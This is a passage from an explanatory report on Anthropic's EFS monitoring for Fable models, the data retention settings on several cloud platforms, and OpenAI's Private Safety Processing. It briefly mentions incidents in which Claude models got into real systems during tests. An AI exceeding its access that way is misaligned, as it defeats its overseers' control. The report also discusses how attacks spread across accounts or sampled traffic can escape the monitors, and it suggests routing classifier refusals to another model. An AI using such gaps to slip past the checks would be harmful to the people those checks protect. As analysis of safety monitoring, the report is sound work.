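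If the bank ignored the alert, Fable's real-time filters would still check each request. Anthropic could presumably also suspend the account for breaking the Usage Policy, just as it banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw temporary ZDR after misuse, but the EFS announcement mentions no similar right for EFS.

Anthropic would have little evidence to act on, however. Its staff can't read the conversations, because the records are in the bank's storage and human review is off. They would have to cut off a large customer because of an automated flag that might be wrong, or accept the customer's assurance that the flag was wrong. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer could open the conversation and check.

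How much this matters depends on whether the customer has its own reasons to act. A bank wants to stop a thief who is running up its bill and to know when an agent has broken into its payroll database. It has less reason to act if the misuse harms only outsiders. If a company's managers had approved an attempt to get into a competitor's systems, the alert would go to people who work for those managers. A dishonest member of the security team might also receive the alert about their own conduct. A company can reduce the risk from a dishonest team member by also sending Safety Cases to its auditors or another independent team, but this doesn't reduce the risk when managers have approved the misuse.

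Anthropic limits this risk by choosing who is eligible, and most large regulated companies would have much to lose from such a scheme. Anthropic could limit the risk further, without reading any conversations, by requiring customers to answer each Safety Case within a few days with a short verdict, such as "stolen key, now disabled" or "false alarm". It could suspend access for customers that never replied. A dishonest customer could still lie, but its answer would be on record, and Anthropic would learn how often its alerts were right.

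### Patterns that span several customers

EFS can compare traffic from different accounts within one company because all the records are in that company's storage. It is less clear what happens when an attacker uses accounts from several companies, as the hacktivist in the September threat report did by rotating among stolen keys.

Suppose a thief spreads 200 requests evenly over keys stolen from five companies. At the flag rate in the earlier invented example, each company's monthly total rises by only two flags on average, which is easy to miss. The attack is much easier to see when all 200 requests are viewed together, because they concern the same target. The monitoring would have to read all five companies' storage and compare what it found.

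It could do this without pooling anyone's prompts, by comparing only a few details from each company's records, such as the thief's network address and the name of the target. But the provider would have to hold these details outside the customers' storage during the comparison. The details might also be confidential, since the name of a target company could reveal a planned takeover. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but doesn't say whether that includes the accounts of different customers.

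A second obstacle arises when the companies use different clouds. Pogorelec reports that Amazon operates the safeguards for Bedrock customers, that Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages, and that the whole data flow stays within the provider's environment. If two of the five stolen keys belong to Bedrock customers and the other three to direct Anthropic customers, no single company monitors all five, so Amazon and Anthropic would have to exchange warnings.

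Most of Anthropic's customers are on standard retention, so its staff can study a new kind of attack in that traffic and then add a check for it to the monitoring that runs over EFS records. Nothing has to leave the EFS customers' storage. An attack that appears only among EFS customers is harder to handle, because Anthropic's investigators can't read the records and, by Pogorelec's account, Anthropic can't use them to train a classifier. Unless one of these customers shares what it has found, the others may each have to discover the attack themselves.

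### Evidence on how well the monitoring works

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's report on the beta gives a detection rate or false-alarm rate for EFS. According to Anthropic, the banks were concerned about whether its automated monitoring would meet their regulatory standards. A bank's risk staff will find it hard to approve a detection system without knowing how often it fails.

The closest published figure covers the filters that act on requests as they happen, not cross-request monitoring. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the company's newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, meaning harmless content that the filters wrongly stop. This reduction is given without a baseline, so it could be a fall from 10% of harmless requests to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement comes simply from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software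 vulnerabilities.

EFS may make the monitoring's accuracy harder to measure. When Anthropic's reviewers open flagged conversations under the 30-day rule, they learn which flags were right, so Anthropic can calculate a false-alarm rate for the conversations they check. With EFS, that knowledge is spread across many companies' security teams, and Anthropic gets it only if they choose to share it.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any outside test of EFS. Anthropic planned an independent review of the July incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The review was to be with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. EFS looks for agents that go beyond their instructions, so the incidents give customers a good reason to ask for test results, though they aren't evidence that EFS works badly.

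Customers could produce some evidence themselves. With Anthropic's agreement, the bank's security team could imitate the thief by using a spare key from a rented server at night, and measure how long a Safety Case takes to arrive. If 20 such tests all produced alerts, the bank could say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about 14%, because a system that misses 14% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If eight banks each ran 20 similar tests and all 160 produced alerts, that limit would fall to about 2%, but only for the kinds of attack the banks imitated.

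## How the settings differ between platforms

Where a bank buys Claude determines which settings it must turn on before it can use Fable and which company then holds its records. It can buy from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon and Google each sell one version that they run themselves and another that Anthropic runs. The table covers Fable under the standard 30-day rule, except for the last column, which shows whether the EFS beta supports each platform.

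| Platform | Who holds the records | Whose staff may review them | Where the customer sets retention | EFS beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Workspace | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Workspace | Planned |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | AWS account and Region, or sometimes project | Yes |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google's | Google Cloud project | Yes |
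| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Probably workspace | Planned |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic's | Azure subscription | Not yet |
| Claude Code | Depends on how the developer connects | Same | Same | Planned |
| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Whole organisation | Planned |

In September, Anthropic promised EFS for all these ways of using Claude. It now lists EFS among its arrangements for the Claude API, and Pogorelec described the November beta as running on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, with Foundry still to come. "Planned" means the September promise is the only evidence of EFS support, so a customer on a platform with that label should ask Anthropic before scheduling a move.

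### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools*, Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and processes the data outside AWS's security boundary. A bank that wants Amazon to hold its records therefore needs Bedrock. The two are easy to confuse because customers pay for both through Amazon and log in with Amazon credentials.

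Google keeps every prompt and response from Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. Automated tools search these logs, and authorised Google employees may read flagged prompts and contact the customer. For each Google Cloud project, someone must accept an "Advanced AI Safety Addendum" on the company's behalf before anyone can enable Fable. The platform's administrator role includes permission to accept it, so more people at a bank may be able to do this than its lawyers realise. The bank can restrict that permission or block the models.

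Customer-managed keys don't cover these Google logs under the standard terms, whereas Anthropic lets eligible direct customers use their own keys. It is also unclear whether the logs stay with Google. Google Cloud says customers must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's environment. Google's statement covers only the two June models, so it may be out of date. A bank should get an answer before accepting the addendum, since Anthropic might count as another sub-processor.

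Claude in Microsoft Foundry runs in Microsoft's data centres, but Microsoft says Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, so Anthropic presumably holds the records too. An Azure subscription is the unit in which Microsoft groups and bills a customer's services. Retention applies to a whole subscription, so a customer with ZDR has to create a second one for Fable.

### Claude Code and Claude Enterprise

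Claude Code has no retention setting of its own. If a developer connects with an API key, the setting of the key's workspace applies. Developers who sign in directly use their organisation's Claude Code workspace, where an administrator has to turn retention on separately. If Claude Code runs through Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud account's setting applies and the cloud provider keeps the records.

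On Claude Enterprise, the choice covers the whole organisation. Anthropic doesn't allow ZDR in any Enterprise organisation that can access Covered Models, unless the customer has one of the September options. A bank therefore can't switch on retention for one team and keep ZDR for the rest. Anthropic says it is adding a control for the Primary Owner, the account's most senior administrator. It also offers to set up a separate sandbox organisation for customers that don't want to change their main one.

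### How Amazon brought the records back inside AWS

On Bedrock, AWS runs a copy of each model in accounts that the model's developer can't enter, according to an answer in *Amazon Bedrock*, a thread on Amazon's help forum, AWS re:Post. With earlier Claude models, Anthropic never received the prompts.

That changed with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. To use it, a customer had to set its retention mode to `provider_data_share`, which let Bedrock keep prompts and outputs and share them with Anthropic. AWS warned that once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Under the AWS Service Terms, a customer who opted in also instructed AWS to transfer their content and associated metadata to Anthropic.

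AWS dropped this requirement on 1 September 2026, the day it began selling Fable 5.1. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that the AWS Service Terms dated 20 August contained the consent to transfer data to Anthropic and the version dated 1 September did not. The replacement mode, `aws_review`, was working the same day. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) includes the log of an account that had been on the old mode since 9 June and switched at 19:49 UTC on 1 September. A week later, AWS (2026) described `aws_review` as new and the old mode as "legacy".

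Under `aws_review`, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs within its own boundary for up to 30 days. AWS staff do any human review, and Anthropic receives nothing. The change applies to Fable 5 and the later models.

If AWS transferred records from the summer to Anthropic, as its terms allowed, Anthropic should have deleted most of them by about 1 October. It could still hold any that its safety systems flagged. A bank that used Fable 5 on Bedrock before September should ask both companies what happened to its data.

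AWS is inconsistent about how much its staff may read. In its abuse detection guide, AWS limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but in its retention guide it says that it may review "any request" to a model such as Fable 5. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account and can suspend access if nobody replies, so a bank should check that someone reads that inbox.

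### What each Bedrock mode allows

| Mode | What the customer permits | Can it use Fable under standard terms? |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | No retention | No |
| `default` | Retention by AWS if the model requires it, but no human review | No |
| `aws_review` | Retention and human review by AWS | Yes |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | Everything above, plus sharing with the developer, which AWS no longer does | Yes |
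| `inherit` | Whatever a broader setting permits | Only if that setting permits review |

New accounts start on `inherit`. For each request, Bedrock checks the project's mode, then the account's mode in that Region, then the model's default, and uses the first one that isn't `inherit`.

A mode sets the most data retention and review that a customer will accept, and each model has its own minimum. Claude Opus 4.8 can run with no retention, so Bedrock stores none of its traffic even in an account set to `aws_review`. Fable needs human review, so a company that accepts storage but not human review can't use it on Bedrock's standard terms and would need temporary ZDR or EFS.

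Customers that opted in during June don't have to do anything, because the old mode, `provider_data_share`, still satisfies Fable's requirement. But AWS recommends `aws_review`, since that name matches what happens. Another reason to switch is that an account left on `provider_data_share` still permits AWS to share its data, which could matter if AWS resumed sharing.

### Turning on retention in one workspace

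Suppose the bank has ZDR across its organisation on the Claude Platform and wants one team to use Fable 5.1 under standard retention. The bank doesn't have temporary ZDR, which would make the change unnecessary. An Admin, Owner or Primary Owner can make the change as Anthropic describes:

1. Create a new workspace for the team. The default workspace follows the organisation's setting, so it can't be the exception.
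2. Open the Data retention page in the Claude Console and select the new workspace from the menu at the top.
3. Choose "Standard data retention (30-day retention)" and save.
4. Accept the terms in the box that appears. They apply Section F of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms to this workspace, and retention doesn't start until someone accepts them.
5. Check the result on the Workspaces page, where each workspace's menu has a "Data retention" entry.
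6. Send a harmless test request to Fable 5.1 with a key from the new workspace.

In rare cases, the change takes up to an hour. If the bank uses an existing workspace, its current API keys keep working. Other members of the workspace can see the setting but can't change it.

The bank should use this workspace only for Fable. ZDR does not apply there while retention is on, so Anthropic would also keep any Opus requests sent from it, which the bank could have sent from another workspace without Anthropic keeping them. An administrator can usually turn retention off later, but this removes the workspace from any programme that requires retention.

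### Doing the same on Bedrock

On Bedrock, switching to `aws_review` doesn't make AWS store traffic from models such as Opus 4.8, so the bank can keep ZDR for those models without separating them from Fable. The reason to separate Fable is to control who can use it and with what data. If the whole bank shares one AWS account, the switch could let a programmer on the mergers team send a confidential file to Fable by choosing a different model name.

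In June, AWS recommended a separate Bedrock project for Fable 5, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Most users of Fable 5.1 can't use this approach. Bedrock has two endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests), `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`, and projects exist only on `bedrock-mantle`. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model on that endpoint in only one Region, which is reserved for US government work. AWS still gives instructions for enabling Fable 5.1 in a project, but in other Regions the setting has to cover the whole account within that Region.

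The closest equivalent to a new workspace is therefore a separate AWS account:

1. Create an AWS account that only the Fable team can use.
2. If a company-wide policy forbids retention, exempt this account from it.
3. Run `aws bedrock put-account-data-retention --mode aws_review`, with the command-line tool set to the Region from which the team will call Fable. The administrator needs specific permission to change retention.
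4. Run `aws bedrock get-account-data-retention` to confirm the new mode.
5. Set the bank's other accounts to `none`, and apply a policy that stops anyone from changing them.
6. Send a harmless test request.

The `none` setting in the fifth step also blocks any other model that requires retention, so the bank should first check which models its teams use.

### Errors that stop a request

| What the customer sees | Where | Likely cause |
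|---|---|---|
| A message that the organisation or workspace "must have data retention enabled" | Claude API | The workspace has ZDR |
| The model's status is "unavailable", with a reason that names the current mode | Model list on `bedrock-mantle` | The mode doesn't permit human review |
| `ValidationException` | Request through `bedrock-runtime` | The mode doesn't permit human review |
| "Not authorized to perform: bedrock:PutAccountDataRetention" | Attempt to change the mode | The user or key lacks permission |
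| A normal response with the stop reason "refusal" | Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | A safety classifier blocked the request |

The last row concerns refusals, which a developer could easily mistake for a retention problem. AWS says that Fable 5.1 refuses requests materially more often than earlier Claude models. Changing the retention mode won't prevent them, so the customer's software has to handle them, for example by resending the request to an Opus model.

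Developers can also waste time looking in their own code for the cause of a retention error. Fuentes, in *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock*, showed that selecting Fable 5 in Claude Code produced the error "data retention mode 'default' is not available for this model". No setting in Claude Code could fix it, because the block was in the AWS account. The quickest way to diagnose the error is to request the model's details from `bedrock-mantle`. The response includes the current mode, whether it comes from the account or the model's default, and the modes the model accepts.

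Fuentes, who works at AWS, had to change the mode twice. The first command used Bedrock's general control interface and didn't make the model available on `bedrock-mantle`. A second command, sent to `bedrock-mantle` itself, did. AWS's current instructions also give a separate command for each endpoint. Fuentes used the old mode, so anyone following the June guide now should use `aws_review` instead.

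A mode set in the wrong Region produces the same errors and is harder to spot. Suppose the bank's administrator sets `aws_review` in Northern Virginia, but the loan software calls Bedrock in Oregon. Oregon is still on `inherit`, so the requests fail. The administrator checks Virginia, sees the right mode and concludes that the problem is in the software. The administrator needs to check the mode in the Region that the software calls.

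### Where the stored text ends up

Even with the right mode set in the right Region, AWS may store the records in another Region. Outside the US government Regions, Fable 5.1 on Bedrock is available only through cross-Region inference, which can send a request to another Region for processing. AWS stores the record in the Region that processed the request.

A customer in Northern Virginia can limit processing to three Regions in the United States. Customers in Frankfurt, Dublin or any other European Region on AWS's list have only the global option, which can send a request anywhere AWS offers the model. A bank that must keep its records in the EU therefore cannot guarantee that they stay there if it uses Fable 5.1 on Bedrock under standard retention. ZDR would avoid the stored record, but a loan file could still leave Europe for processing.

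Google's terms are better on this point because Google stores the logs in the region or group of regions that the customer chose for its project. Microsoft Foundry offers a choice between global processing and processing in the United States, which doesn't help a European bank.

### Changes that the security team may miss

No error appears when an employee turns retention on without approval. The bank would look for the change in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity. InfoQ reported that CloudTrail records activity on the newer endpoint under `bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com` and ordinary Bedrock activity under `bedrock.amazonaws.com`. People can change the retention mode through either, so the bank should monitor both. A monitoring rule written before June probably checks only `bedrock.amazonaws.com` and would miss changes made through the newer endpoint.

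Preventing the change is safer. On AWS, a company can block every mode except `none` with a service control policy, a rule that limits what anyone in its accounts can do. AWS publishes a separate version for each of the two routes, and a company that applies only one leaves the other route unprotected.

Such a policy prevents changes to an account's mode but doesn't set it, as AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* explains. An account that was on `provider_data_share` in June would stay there, and its users could still call Fable. InfoQ advised teams that had opted in during June to apply such a policy to restore zero retention, but they also have to set their accounts to `none`.

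The data retention setting on AWS is separate for each account and Region. AWS lists 33 Regions outside its government cloud from which customers can call Fable 5.1, so a bank with 50 AWS accounts could have up to 1,650 settings to check, or fewer if it has disabled Regions it doesn't use. AWS suggests several ways to automate this, including a simple script. New accounts start on `inherit`, so the bank has to change the setting whenever it opens one. Requests to Fable fail under `inherit`, so that setting is safe for Fable as long as nobody changes it. But it doesn't guarantee zero retention for other models, some of which let AWS keep data by default.

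## Whether this is zero retention, and how OpenAI's system compares

Anthropic says that EFS "combines the privacy of zero data retention" with monitoring. It argues that neither it nor its cloud partner keeps a copy once a record reaches the customer's storage. Critics answer that a copy still exists and that Anthropic's software still reads it. They add that the customer must now guard the copy, investigate the alerts and pay for storage.

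Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, made the main objection a few days before the launch. It argued that where a mandatory copy lives and whether one exists are separate questions, and that Anthropic's plan changed only the location. (Popular AI covers AI that people run on their own hardware, so its readers are unlikely to be easy to satisfy on this.)

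Part of the dispute is over what "zero data retention" means. It can mean that the provider keeps nothing, which Anthropic's ordinary ZDR contracts promise, with exceptions. Many people take it to mean that no record has to exist anywhere.

### Four questions about the record

The answers below concern the text of ordinary requests. The EFS column assumes that the customer has chosen to store the records itself.

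| | Ordinary ZDR | Temporary ZDR | 30-day rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a copy exist after the answer? | Only under an exception, such as a safety flag | Same | Yes, for at least 30 days | Yes, for the length of the monitoring window |
| Who holds it? | The provider, if there is one | Same | The provider | The customer, in rented cloud storage |
| Who or what can read it? | Approved reviewers can read flagged text | Same | Monitoring software, and approved reviewers after a flag, for example | Monitoring software and the customer's staff |
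| Who can be compelled to hand it over? | The provider, for whatever it kept | Same | The provider | The customer and its storage host, and possibly the provider |

The critics are right that a copy exists. The Stack reported that customers could store the data "under their own retention policies", but a bank that deleted its records after a day would defeat the monitoring. A bank that moves from temporary ZDR to EFS in January will go from no mandatory record to a rolling archive, so the two arrangements do not give the same privacy. The difference is small for the many banks that already keep their own logs of AI use, but under EFS they can no longer choose whether to keep them.

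Anthropic has the stronger argument about who holds the copy, at least for customers that choose to store the records themselves. A company that turns on only automated review leaves its records with the provider, which is not zero retention.

It is harder to say who can read the record. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* warns that a promise about a company's employees does not cover its systems. That is true, but even under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic's software reads every prompt once, while the model is answering. Under EFS, it can read a loan file again weeks later, perhaps to look for something nobody was checking for when the bank sent it.

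EFS clearly gives more privacy from human readers than the 30-day rule does. It may even give more than ordinary ZDR, if the two-year exception for flagged sessions doesn't apply to EFS.

### Who can be made to hand the record over

In The New York Times' suit against OpenAI, the court first ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs. The suit then compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic could face both kinds of order under the 30-day rule, but under either form of ZDR it could hand over only the data kept under the exceptions.

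For EFS, the answer depends on what "control" means, as it does under the CLOUD Act. In ordinary lawsuits, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side demand documents that the other side controls, even if someone else holds them. Rule 45 applies the same test to anyone outside the lawsuit who receives a subpoena.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether being able to get a document amounts to controlling it. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required a legal right to obtain the documents on demand and refused to make an American accounting firm produce its Swiss affiliate's files. In *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, said a court may order production from a party that has access to documents and the "practical ability" to possess them, if the other side can't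 get them.

Anthropic would therefore have a stronger defence in California, where it could argue that the bank lets it read the records only for monitoring and gives it no right to take copies. In New York, where the Times sued OpenAI, a plaintiff could point out that the software fetches the records routinely. But the plaintiff could usually subpoena the bank instead, so even a New York court would have a good reason to send the demand to the bank. Neither case involved AI monitoring, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had addressed the question.

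Moving from the 30-day rule to EFS helps a bank even if it eventually has to produce the same text. Under EFS, the bank would normally receive a legal demand itself, and its own lawyers could object on grounds such as privilege. Under the 30-day rule, it would depend on Anthropic to tell it about the order and perhaps to fight it.

### The work that moves to the customer

Help Net Security told security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Staffing it costs more than storage, which came to about $38 a month in the earlier example. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and sick leave. A large bank already has such a team, but a 20-person law firm would have to hire a security company, giving another outsider access to alerts about its clients' work.

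For a customer that comes from ordinary ZDR, most of this work is new, because there was no required record to search.

EFS with customer-owned storage can fairly be called zero retention on the provider's side, if the copy awaiting transfer is short-lived and the two-year exception doesn't apply. The phrase "complete privacy", which Willing quotes from the launch announcement, is an overstatement. A bank could tell its clients that its AI supplier keeps none of their files, but it couldn't tell them that nobody keeps a record of what it sent.

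### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI faces the same conflict and has arrived at a similar design. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

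OpenAI said that customers with ZDR would keep the text on infrastructure they control. It was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

When PSP finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text to support an appeal. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps suspect images for manual review even under ZDR, an exception that predates PSP.

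The preview left out most of the technical detail, which OpenAI promised to publish in a white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until then, nobody outside OpenAI could check the central claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at the company reading them. By November, OpenAI was citing the white paper in its developer documentation.

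### What the rollout of PSP revealed

OpenAI began to roll PSP out to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Convective, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, summarised OpenAI's implementation guide:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon S3 or Azure storage, with a 30-day expiry.
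3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy of it.
4. The customer must make sure that its own deletion rules don't remove the record early.

If the customer uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.

OpenAI's version of zero data retention can also leave a 30-day record. Convective called the design careful but said it isn't what most compliance teams picture when they read "zero retention". The objection to Anthropic's wording applies at least as strongly to OpenAI's, because OpenAI calls its arrangement "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", while Anthropic gave its system a new name and compared its privacy with that of ZDR.

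OpenAI's promise of ZDR is also less firm than the August announcement suggested. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after telling them in writing. It can move such a customer to either of two arrangements:

- Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff don't review them unless the law requires it.
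- Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

Like Anthropic's 30-day rule, Safety Retention lets people at the provider read flagged text. But it applies to customers whom OpenAI has singled out, while Anthropic's rule applied to every customer of a model.

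Private Retention appears to be the option to store data at OpenAI that the company previewed in August, but the documentation doesn't repeat the promise that customers will control the encryption keys. It refers readers to an appendix of the white paper for more. Control of the keys matters because a court can order OpenAI to decrypt a log that it can decrypt on its own.

### EFS and PSP compared

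| | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Availability in early December | Public beta for eligible organisations | Phased rollout to eligible API customers |
| Customer storage supported | Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage | Amazon S3, Azure |
| Exchanges stored | Recent traffic in general | Those that a classifier flags or a sample includes |
| Length of the record | Not published, probably 30 days | 30 days |
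| Encryption key | Customer can control it | Customer can control it when it stores the records |
| What the provider's staff learn | Not stated | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer, though OpenAI may act on the signal |

The biggest practical difference is how much text each system stores. Suppose OpenAI's classifiers flag 1% of the bank's 2 million monthly requests and the sampling policy picks 2% of the rest. Both rates are invented, and Convective gives no real ones. PSP would then store about 60,000 requests a month, while EFS would store all 2 million if it records every request. The smaller archive is easier to protect, and a court could demand much less from it.

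Sampling weakens detection of attacks whose parts all look harmless. If an attacker sends 200 requests and the classifiers flag none of them, PSP would store four on average at a sampling rate of 2%. The chance of storing at least two, the minimum for any comparison, would be about 91%. For an attacker who needs only 30 requests, the chance falls to 12%. A later search for a newly discovered kind of attack would also miss most of the old traffic. OpenAI could partly compensate by counting classifier results for requests it doesn't store, since the exclusion it promises ZDR customers covers their content but not necessarily the metadata derived from it.

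The two companies also differ in what they let themselves learn about customers. In the stolen key example, OpenAI would see a serious cyber alert on the bank's account and could suspend it, even if nobody at the bank was awake. Under EFS, the bank might be the only one to know. But a series of severe biology alerts on a drug company's account would also reveal something about its research to OpenAI, which would have to decide what to do without seeing the work.

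In August, when Anthropic still insisted on holding the records itself, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in one respect, since it has not said that it keeps even the alert.

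Customers can't fully compare the two systems. Anthropic hasn't published the length of its window or the maximum delay before a record leaves its systems. Neither the developer documentation nor Convective's summary specifies what PSP's index contains, and an index that listed the time, user and subject of each exchange would itself be sensitive. Neither company had disclosed its criteria for treating something as a cyberattack or as unsafe when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared around the September launch.

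### What would count as proof

The banks that helped design EFS seem content with control over storage, keys and access. A bank can see in its storage logs each time Anthropic's software fetched a record, but not what the software did with it afterwards. If Anthropic kept a copy, the bank couldn't detect it with any test run from outside. Gogia made the same point about PSP in CBINEWS, saying that the architecture is feasible and the difficult part is verifying it.

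An outside auditor could inspect the system, and would need to check how long records wait before transfer, who can change the monitoring software, and whether the software sends out anything besides the alerts. Companies already buy similar audits of their general security, in which an accounting firm tests a supplier's controls over several months. But such an audit covers a past period, and Anthropic could change the software soon afterward.

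Hardware attestation can provide a check each time the software runs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes it as a cryptographic process that proves that a protected area of a computer is running the expected hardware and software. Applied to EFS, it could work like this:

1. The monitoring software starts in a protected area of a processor, which even the machine's operator can't normally look into.
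2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The bank's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a version that the bank has approved.
4. If they match, the key service unlocks the records for that software. If anyone has changed the software, the fingerprint is different and the records stay locked.

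AWS's key service can already apply a rule like this to software that runs in AWS's own protected environments. The key policy that Anthropic asks customers to install instead checks Anthropic's identity and the customer's organisation ID. These checks establish which company is requesting the records but not which program will read them.

The fingerprint proves that the software is the approved version, but someone still has to check what that version does. An auditor could inspect the code, or Anthropic could publish it, though publishing it might help attackers avoid detection. Anthropic would also want to update the software whenever it learned of a new attack, and each update would need approval. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users of such systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse monitoring.

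Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and related techniques give "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Red Hat cites an Anthropic white paper on the need for attestation in both directions when a customer sends private data to a company's secret model.

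Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions attestation or an outside audit. A customer considering OpenAI's system should look for both in the white paper before signing. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found no published independent audit of either design, and called the two plans "a roadmap, not a guarantee".

OpenAI later announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These evaluators could find out whether PSP catches misuse, but the announced subjects don't include whether OpenAI's staff can read a customer's text.

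Some critics would reject both systems whatever an auditor found. A post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, introduces OpenPCC, an open standard for confidential AI computing. The post argues that prompts are safe from subpoenas, theft and leaks only if they are never stored. Ordinary ZDR would also fail that test, because of its exceptions. OpenPCC also hides who sent each request, so a provider would find it very hard to link the parts of an attack that one account spread across several requests.
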